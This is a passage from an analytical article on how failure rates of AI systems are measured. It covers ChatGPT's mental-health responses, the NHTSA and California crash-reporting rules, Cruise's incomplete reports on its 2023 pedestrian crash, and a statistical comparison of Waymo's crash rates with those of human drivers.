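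Neither figure is a failure rate for ChatGPT, because a message from someone in distress is an opportunity to fail and only a bad response is a failure. On a test of more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, OpenAI scored its updated model as 92% compliant with the behaviour it wanted and the previous one as 27% compliant. If these results applied to the 0.01% of messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the new model would respond badly to eight in every million messages overall, and the old one to 73. The old model would be failing most of the people who needed a careful answer, even though 73 in a million looks tiny. The real rates are probably lower, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

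The best denominator for this failure is therefore the number of conversations with someone in distress, but OpenAI first has to find them. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million messages, it will flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the measured rate will be about 11 times the true one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. Judging the responses is also difficult, since the clinicians who rated them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

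These rates date from October 2025, and OpenAI cautioned then that its later measurements might not be comparable. ChatGPT's models and users have changed since, so the old percentages can't simply be multiplied by today's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Messages can also be too small a unit. In a post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages and become clear only over time. A reviewer who judges each reply separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, even though ChatGPT failed to recognise that the user was in danger. To count such failures, the reviewer has to read the whole conversation, and sometimes several conversations with the same user.

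## How do reporting rules and incentives distort the figures?

A failure rate can be wrong even if its denominator is right. Someone has to decide which events count as failures, notice them, classify them, disclose the exposure and choose when to publish, and the company that runs the system usually does most of this. The resulting errors can make the system look better or worse than it is. For example, self-driving companies have to report minor collisions that human drivers often don't report, which makes their cars look worse by comparison.

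### Which crashes count

NHTSA's Standing General Order is the only national source of data on crashes of self-driving vehicles in the United States. It binds only the companies NHTSA has named in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They have to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires more reports for self-driving systems than for driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD.

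| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
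| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

NHTSA expects to receive reports of about 3,700 crashes a year involving driver assistance and 5,400 involving self-driving systems. These totals don't show which technology is more dangerous, because nearly half of the self-driving crashes are minor ones that a driver-assistance company would not have to report.

Until June 2025, self-driving companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. If a third of a company's earlier reports were of contacts too small to report now, its crash count would have dropped by a third that month even if its driving had not improved. A trend that spans June 2025 is too favourable unless the analyst removes the small contacts from the earlier counts.

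The $1,000 limit also changes the mix of reported crashes. NHTSA designed it to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car. Without those cases, self-driving cars will be the striking vehicle in a larger share of the remaining reports, even if their driving hasn't changed.

The figures leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses because reporting them would mean more work for companies, so its order doesn't cover Waymo's two freeway incidents of November 2026.

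### Who notices them

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if nobody has verified the information. The rule works better for self-driving cars, which usually have many sensors and record crashes in detail. A manufacturer may never hear of a driver-assistance crash if the car sends no data and nobody complains. A manufacturer whose cars send little data will therefore tend to look safer than one whose cars send a lot.

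The 2025 amendment also ended the duty to file a report for months without crashes, so a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticised the amendment for not meaningfully addressing underreporting by companies.

In 2026, several commenters asked NHTSA to have the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Those checks are most likely to catch serious crashes, so the counts of deaths and hospital cases deserve more trust than the counts of crashes with minor damage. Companies also risk a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series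 of violations.

Duplicate reports have the opposite effect. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, started with 1,692 records on highly automated vehicles and found only 977 separate incidents. Cruise's owner, General Motors, had filed its own report on every Cruise incident, so counting records would have at least doubled Cruise's crash total. The study also excluded about a quarter of the 977 incidents because they happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash. The 2025 amendment removes most of the duplication by letting one company report for all those involved, unless another has different information.

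### What Cruise left out

Cruise reported a crash on time but omitted that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

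The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, at the agency's request, but its written report and its 11 October follow-up both left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. NHTSA had already discovered the omission by watching the video.

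California's regulators had a similar experience. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes a phone call on 3 October in which a Cruise employee said that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission received the full video on 19 October. On 24 October, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, a statement the ruling calls misleading. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing the same day.

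Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle. The commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full details. Cruise eventually paid that amount, the maximum penalty, as Claims Journal (2024) reported in June. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also amended four other reports, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to give more detail about the role of its software. In November, Cruise admitted to having submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors can pursue the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years.

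The omission changed how a reader would classify the crash, but not Cruise's crash count, because the company had reported the crash within a day. In Cruise's first account, a human driver caused the crash and the Cruise car stopped. The full account adds a serious failure of Cruise's software: the car then drove on with a person under it. Anyone who sorted crashes by cause would have put this one in the wrong group, making Cruise look safer than it was.

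IIHS argues that self-driving companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the rules is a business risk. The risk is real, since losing its permit did Cruise far more damage than $2.1 million in penalties, but Cruise still filed an incomplete report twice.

A company can also understate a crash's severity in good faith, because some injuries become known only later. Tesla later upgraded the severity of one of its July 2025 robotaxi crashes to include hospitalisation. NHTSA expects companies to update about 4% of their five-day reports on self-driving systems and 9% of those on driver assistance. Injury rates based on the most recent reports are therefore likely to be slightly too low.

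### What the public cannot read

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA sees all three, but the public version leaves out any part the company has marked confidential.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is that competitors could use these details to learn how well each version works and where it performs poorly. This is a fair reason to withhold technical information, but a much weaker reason to withhold the basic facts of a collision on a public road, which other drivers can see and the police may record. NHTSA partly accepts this distinction. It requires companies to justify each request and limit it to specific information, and it refuses confidentiality for the rest of the form because police reports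 and crash databases usually contain the same kind of information.

Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read. Companies had withheld some descriptions completely, as Tesla later did for the Cybercab crashes. Redactions don't change the crash count, but they prevent outsiders from calculating a failure rate for a single release or excluding crashes that someone else caused.

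A self-driving company has more to gain from hiding its full crash descriptions if its cars cause most of their own crashes. Most companies would probably look better if the public could read the descriptions, because the self-driving vehicle was possibly the main contributor in only 23 of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough for a police report.

### Miles that nobody has to disclose

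The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. NHTSA defended this in May 2026, calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. The agency doesn't intend the data for comparing companies, and it can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation.

Crash counts published without mileage make a growing fleet look increasingly dangerous, even if its crash rate hasn't changed. A company that publishes its miles can choose which ones to include. The failure rate will be too low if the company includes supervised miles but counts only driverless crashes, and too high if it leaves out miles driven without passengers but counts the crashes that happened on them.

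Voluntary disclosure also distorts industry-wide figures. Companies with low crash rates have the most reason to publish their mileage, so the available rates probably come from the safer companies. Waymo's figures are evidence about Waymo, but they shouldn't be applied to competitors that keep their mileage secret.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. The supervised figures would cover both human drivers in the car and remote supervision. The researchers also propose several changes to the crash reports:

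- one clearly marked main record for each crash, even if several companies report it
- a ban on redacting a whole description
- standard codes for damage, such as a scratched bumper or broken glass, instead of phrases like "minor damage"
- the injury scale that police databases already use
- a record of who or what was driving immediately before impact, with remote driving kept separate from remote advice

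NHTSA has already required most of this mileage data from one company, Cruise. Under a settlement, Cruise had to report its miles, the number of vehicles and their mode of operation for each zip code, usually every 90 days. It also had to summarise important software updates, which would help link crashes to releases.

NHTSA objects to requiring mileage reports from every company because of the extra work, but this would probably be small, since companies need to keep track of their vehicles anyway. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, and allows two hours for each crash report. If a monthly mileage report also took two hours, the 67 self-driving companies that NHTSA expects to report would spend another 1,608 hours a year, an increase of 8%.

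In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now. The current version runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which could give supporters of mandatory mileage reporting another chance to argue for it.

### California's disengagement reports

California has collected data on both failures and miles for longer, but its measure of failure was poor. Since 2014, it has required companies with testing permits to report each year how often a safety driver took over because of a technology failure or another concern. The test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*.

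The companies themselves judged which interventions met this description. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each have 200 takeovers by safety drivers. One counts only the 10 in which a crash seemed likely, and reports a disengagement every 10,000 miles. The other also counts 30 in which the driver was uneasy, and reports one every 2,500 miles. Its reported rate is four times as high, although the two companies' cars may drive equally well.

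Omitting interventions from the reports makes the failure rate too low, while cautious drivers and difficult streets raise it. A company could also improve its figures by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The reports are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies, but they can help one company track its own progress if its routes, drivers and counting rules stay the same.

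California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules expand reporting on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Inside Global Tech adds that the duty to report system failures depends on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

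Hard braking leaves less room for judgement than a disengagement because sensors can measure it against a fixed threshold, but someone still has to decide what counts as a "system failure". The new rules also provide evidence from outside the companies. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The number of notices will depend partly on where the police patrol, but the company doesn't decide which violations they see.

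State rules like these may not last, because NHTSA wants consistent federal requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If the federal requirements still excluded mileage, replacing California's rules with them would deprive the public of mileage data it might otherwise have had for calculating rates.

### Publishing after a good quarter

A company can mislead readers with accurate figures if it publishes only the favourable ones. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 2 million miles a quarter and has the same crash rate as human drivers, two crashes per million miles. It will average four crashes a quarter, but the number will vary by chance. The company publishes its results only for quarters with two crashes or fewer.

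Under the Poisson model, about 24% of quarters qualify. The average number of crashes in the published quarters is

$$\frac{0\,P(0)+1\,P(1)+2\,P(2)}{P(0)+P(1)+P(2)} \approx 1.54$$

The published crash rate is therefore 0.77 per million miles, which makes the fleet appear 62% safer than human drivers even though it is no safer. The company has a 66% chance of at least one publishable quarter within a year and an 89% chance within two years.

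The false result looks stronger as the company publishes more quarters. Over three years, it would publish about three of its 12 quarterly results, with around five crashes in total. Human drivers would have had 12 crashes over the same distance. If the published quarters hadn't been selected, the chance of five crashes or fewer at the human crash rate would be about 2%, so a reader who didn't know about the other nine quarters would consider the improvement statistically significant.

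The choice of an end date can have the same effect, especially for claims of zero failures, which a company can make only until the first failure occurs. The data in Tesla's report on 3.1 million driverless miles end on 18 October 2026, in the middle of a month, though this does not show that Tesla chose the date because of the result. A company can remove doubt about its choice of dates by committing to a publication schedule in advance and keeping to it after bad quarters.

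### Human crashes that never reach the police

The human benchmark also leaves out many crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal study by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), which found that drivers did not report over half of American crashes in 2019 to the police, including about a third of crashes with injuries. Some crashes were too minor to require a report, but people also avoid reporting crashes to keep their insurance premiums from rising.

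Underreporting of human crashes makes automated cars look worse. If half of human crashes go unreported, a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers and reports every crash will appear to have twice their crash rate. For injury crashes, its rate will appear 50% higher. Expensive sensors add to the problem, because a light knock that would barely mark an ordinary car can cause more than $1,000 of damage to a self-driving one.

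Researchers can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, as Waymo does. The estimate relies on what people tell researchers about those crashes, which may have been more or less serious than the minor contacts in the self-driving data. If the estimate is too high, it makes self-driving cars look safer, compared with human drivers, than they are.

Another solution is to count only serious crashes, such as those with an airbag deployment, which are harder to leave unreported. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves far fewer crashes to compare. Teoh and colleagues instead judged for themselves which self-driving crashes a person would have reported. This method is necessarily subjective, and they warn that nobody will be able to read every crash description as fleets grow.

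The damage threshold for police reporting also differs between states. During the study period, it was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. The Phoenix police data may therefore include smaller human crashes that the Los Angeles data omit, which would raise the human benchmark in Phoenix and make a self-driving fleet there look better.

### Lists of AI failures without a count of uses

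Outside transport, the public often has only a list of failures. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm, largely from news stories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a database called MAUDE for reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may choose to. The FDA warns against using these reports alone to calculate failure rates or compare devices.

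Suppose a program that looks for tumours in X-rays has 20 reported failures in one year and 60 in the next. The same reports are consistent with a fall or a rise in the reported failure rate, depending on how much hospitals used the program. If they used it on 1 million images in the first year and 5 million in the second, the rate fell from 20 per million to 12. If use stayed the same, the rate tripled.

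Many failures also go unreported. Doctors may not discover a missed tumour for years, and may then blame the person who read the image, not the program. News coverage raises the count for famous chatbots, because their mistakes are more likely to become stories than the same mistakes by obscure ones. More reports can therefore mean worse performance, wider use or greater public interest.

Such lists are still useful for finding problems. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a certain failure cannot happen, and similar reports from several hospitals after the same update suggest a fault in the update. Crash reports on driver-assistance systems have informed many NHTSA investigations, although the agency's reporting order doesn't require companies to provide mileage.

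A list of failures can also support a minimum failure rate if we know the most that people could have used the system. Suppose investigators confirm 40 failures of the X-ray program in a year. If 200 hospitals have it and none can process more than 50,000 images a year, it handled at most 10 million images and failed at least four times per million. The list cannot support a maximum rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported.

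## Do Waymo's miles show that it crashes less often than human drivers?

Waymo's record is the strongest example of using operating exposure as evidence of reliability, because it combines mandatory crash reports, published mileage and local human benchmarks. Tesla has 3.1 million driverless miles, about a hundredth of Waymo's 271.3 million.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it files under the Standing General Order. It counts crashes involving contact with its car, regardless of fault. It excludes legally parked cars and crashes its car may have contributed to without contact, because police databases don't count vehicles in either situation.

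The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo advises against using a national average because crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with four injury crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers when compared with the city average, even though it crashes less often than they would with the same mix of driving.

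Correcting for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police raises the human injury rate by 47%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries. Some of those probably go unreported too, so these two comparisons may make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The table shows the results through June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

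| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Without the underreporting correction, the last row would show about 696 injury crashes for human drivers and a 74% reduction for Waymo. The correction is based on national surveys and insurance data. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the estimate.

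In its September announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, reasoning that each of the 841 avoided crashes would have injured at least one person. "At least" is wrong because 841 is itself an estimate, which would fall to about 513 without the correction for underreporting.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report describes an injury as incapacitating or fatal. It reports 55 fewer such crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo had three. The percentages for individual cities fit this count, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

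With so few crashes, chance could have changed the count considerably. The upper end of the exact interval is the expected number of crashes, $m$, at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer:

$$e^{-m}\left(1+m+\frac{m^2}{2}+\frac{m^3}{6}\right) = 0.025, \qquad m \approx 8.77$$

The lower end is 0.62, at which the chance of three or more crashes is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The data therefore put Waymo's rate far below the human rate, but don't show whether it is a seventh of that rate or a hundredth.

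Waymo's count of serious crashes may still rise. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. Both percentages imply about three serious crashes, so the latest 100 million miles seem to have added none, although human drivers would have had about 20. This could be luck, since a fleet with Waymo's earlier rate would have a 17% chance of no serious crashes over that distance. But Waymo also marks a case as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report by publication, and recent reports are the most likely to be missing.

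Waymo's crashes also have to meet a stricter test to count as serious than human drivers' crashes do. Waymo requests a police report only if the federal report alleges a serious injury or a death. If the federal report described an injury as moderate, the crash would not count as serious even if the police called the injury incapacitating. The human benchmark relies on the police alone. These gaps could make the 95% somewhat too high, but about 40 more serious crashes would have to be found before the difference from human drivers stopped being statistically significant.

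Waymo's page lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning it had none. This is very strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, but weak evidence in Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet with the human crash rate would have had a less than 0.01% chance of having none in Los Angeles, about 3% in Austin and 15% in Atlanta.

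### Why deaths remain an open question

Waymo doesn't yet report a separate result on deaths, and a rough calculation with the human data from the IIHS study shows why. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in four of Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

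Waymo includes deaths in its count of three serious crashes, so anywhere from zero to three of them were fatal. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have at most one less than 2% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo's improvement on human drivers would therefore be statistically significant only if at most one of its three crashes was fatal.

Even a much safer fleet could easily fail this test at the current mileage. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the human rate, it would have a 66% chance of having at most one fatal crash. If its rate were half the human rate, the chance would be 20%. The fleet needs about 400 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of demonstrating an 80% reduction by the two-sided standard Waymo uses. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that mileage in early 2027. That mileage is lower than the 580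 million miles calculated earlier from RAND's death rate, mainly because the IIHS data count every vehicle in a fatal crash and so give a higher rate.

Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks in advance and runs a comparison once a power analysis indicates that it may have enough miles. This policy is sensible because it stops the company from announcing a result on deaths whenever the count happens to look good.

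There are other good reasons to expect fewer deaths, although none of them measures the actual death rate. Alcohol and distraction don't impair Waymo's software, and the company designs its cars to obey speed limits. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

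### Peer review and insurance claims

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers using the methods of its peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025) in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares crash rates by type of crash and focuses on serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any severity. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found that Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than that of human drivers.

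Peer reviewers can judge whether the method is sound, but they don't usually audit the underlying records. Waymo lets others repeat its calculations by publishing its miles, the federal case numbers of its crashes and the outcome it assigned to each.

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, examined liability claims, in which other people hold Waymo responsible for their injuries or damaged property. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have over the same distance. The human baseline covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

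The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Waymo had only two injury claims, so the 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims is wide, from about 71% to 99%.

The average car on the road is older than a robotaxi, so it is useful that Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo (2024) reports 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for this group. Newer human-driven cars are somewhat safer, but the difference accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

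Insurance claims don't depend on whether anybody called the police, and they give some indication of who was responsible. An earlier Swiss Re study found no injury claims over 3.8 million miles. However, claims can take time to arrive, and the work was not independent of Waymo. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes it as an unpaid partnership between Swiss Re and Waymo.

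### What IIHS did differently

Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the self-driving total instead of adjusting the human one. They found 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and first excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't real crashes. They excluded another two that had no usable description, which left 736.

The three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They ignored the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car, which might lead a company to report a scratch that a private driver would not. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

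Of the 159 incidents judged reportable or possibly reportable, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those cars were driverless. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is a rate of 1.28 incidents per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
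| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where humans drove the most miles, but a third of Waymo's miles were in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city corrects for this difference and hardly changes the result. Human drivers would have had about 192 crashes, which makes the reduction 67%.

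The study also shows why the smaller fleet determines the precision. If $x$ is the number of Waymo crashes and $y$ the number of human crashes, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{y}}$$

With 64 Waymo crashes and about 900,000 human ones, the standard error of the log rate ratio is 0.125, almost all of it due to the small number of Waymo crashes. The resulting 95% interval for the reduction in crash rate is 60% to 75%. With only 900 human crashes, the interval would still have been 59% to 76%.

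With only two crashes in the Austin data, Waymo's crash rate there could have been anywhere from 87% lower than human drivers' to almost four times as high. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the researchers pointed out the small sample. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They were rear-ended 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, though the interval includes no difference. This fits Waymo's own data, in which 88 of the 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions and only 15 were crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

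The IIHS data include only three reportable Waymo crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian, and neither rate differs significantly from the human rate. Waymo's larger dataset shows a clearer difference. It has nine cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65, and seven pedestrian injury crashes, where they would have had 93.

### San Francisco: 35% fewer or 90% fewer?

Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes overall there. The figures differ partly because Waymo's counts only crashes with injuries. For those, IIHS found a 76% lower rate, with 0.31 per million miles compared with 1.28 for human drivers.

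The 35% figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and police in California record too few of these. Waymo (2025) gave this as its reason for removing police-reported crashes from its page in June 2025, a year before IIHS published its study. Streetsblog (2026) also suspected that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco result.

The IIHS data support this explanation. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in San Francisco, but only 41% in Austin, where the damage threshold for police reporting is also $1,000. If San Francisco's share were 41%, the human crash rate there would be 3.10 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 50%.

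The two studies also use very different benchmarks for injury crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco during the study period. Waymo's benchmark also gives the most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

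Waymo's benchmark matches its driving better than the IIHS benchmark does, but it relies more on a model of where crashes happen. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 48% below even the uncorrected IIHS benchmark of 1.28. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because Waymo counts minor injuries that IIHS would have left out. The reduction in injury crashes there is therefore probably well above half, but the 90% figure depends on Waymo's adjustments.

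### The RAVE checklist

Both studies refer to the same rules, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. Waymo (2024) describes it as the joint work of industry, academic and insurance researchers, and two of the three IIHS researchers helped write it. The checklist is becoming an international standard.

The checklist requires researchers to deal with the differences between how companies and human drivers report crashes. They must match the outcomes, roads and places in the two datasets as closely as the data allow, and state the remaining limitations. It also recommends giving results as crashes per mile, not miles per crash. Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist for their conservative decision to count every "maybe" as a reportable crash.

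These rules make it harder to get a good result from a careless comparison, such as one between city taxis and a national average, but they still leave room for choice. Researchers from IIHS and Waymo wrote the checklist together, yet their benchmarks for injury crashes in San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

### How much could the objections change the result?

Teoh and colleagues say their subjective coding of incidents may be the study's main weakness. Of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, they judged 25 reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. The reduction in crash rate they found would disappear if about 128 of the 308 were in fact reportable. Counting only the 25 would make the reduction 87%.

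Police involvement suggests that their error was smaller than that. Federal reports mentioned the police in 68% of the incidents judged reportable and 16% of those judged not reportable. Adding 16% of the 308 to Waymo's total would still leave it with 41% fewer crashes than human drivers.

Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 IIHS crashes, or 48%. Crashes of occupied cars led to a known or possible injury 45% of the time, compared with 19% for empty cars. If the empty cars' crashes had also led to injuries 45% of the time, the 81% reduction that IIHS found in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

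Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it drives two miles to replace one mile in a private car. At 18% of the human injury crash rate, those two miles carry 36% of the original risk, so the reduction per passenger mile falls from 82% to 64%.

Waymo may also have driven on easier roads. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit or lighting, so separate crash rates can't be calculated. Waymo's geographic adjustment helps only partly, because a quiet side street and a fast main road can run through the same small area. This is a serious objection to any precise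 figure, especially for serious injuries, which depend heavily on speed. However, easier roads could explain the whole reduction in serious injuries only if Waymo's streets were about 19 times as safe for human drivers as the benchmark assumes.

Streetsblog's headline calls the human safety bar "way too low", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, which includes such drivers. For other tests it uses a model of an attentive, sober driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Removing half of the human injury crashes from the benchmark, but none of the miles, would still leave Waymo's rate 64% lower. So its cars are probably safer than a sober, attentive driver too, though the available data aren't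 enough to measure by how much.

The mileage figures come only from Waymo, so they should ideally be verified independently, but a small error would make little difference. The 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven about a third of the distance it claims. The human mileage estimates are also imperfect. The estimate for San Francisco rose by 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error or a change in state reporting, though Teoh and colleagues found that such jumps didn't substantially affect their conclusions.

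Finally, Waymo's cars can ask a remote human for help in unusual situations. The company says the car still does the driving, and cites an independent audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rates therefore apply to the cars and this service together, which is what passengers use. They don't show how safe the cars would be if Waymo reduced the number of remote staff or if the connection failed for a long time.

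### Where the evidence is sufficient

Waymo has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. IIHS and Waymo both found this using different methods and benchmarks, so one questionable assumption is very unlikely to explain it. Waymo's data also support this finding in Austin and Atlanta, where independent evidence is still lacking. The overall reduction is probably between about 65% and 85%. The 82% figure is reasonable, but its statistical interval of 79% to 85% leaves out most of the uncertainty.

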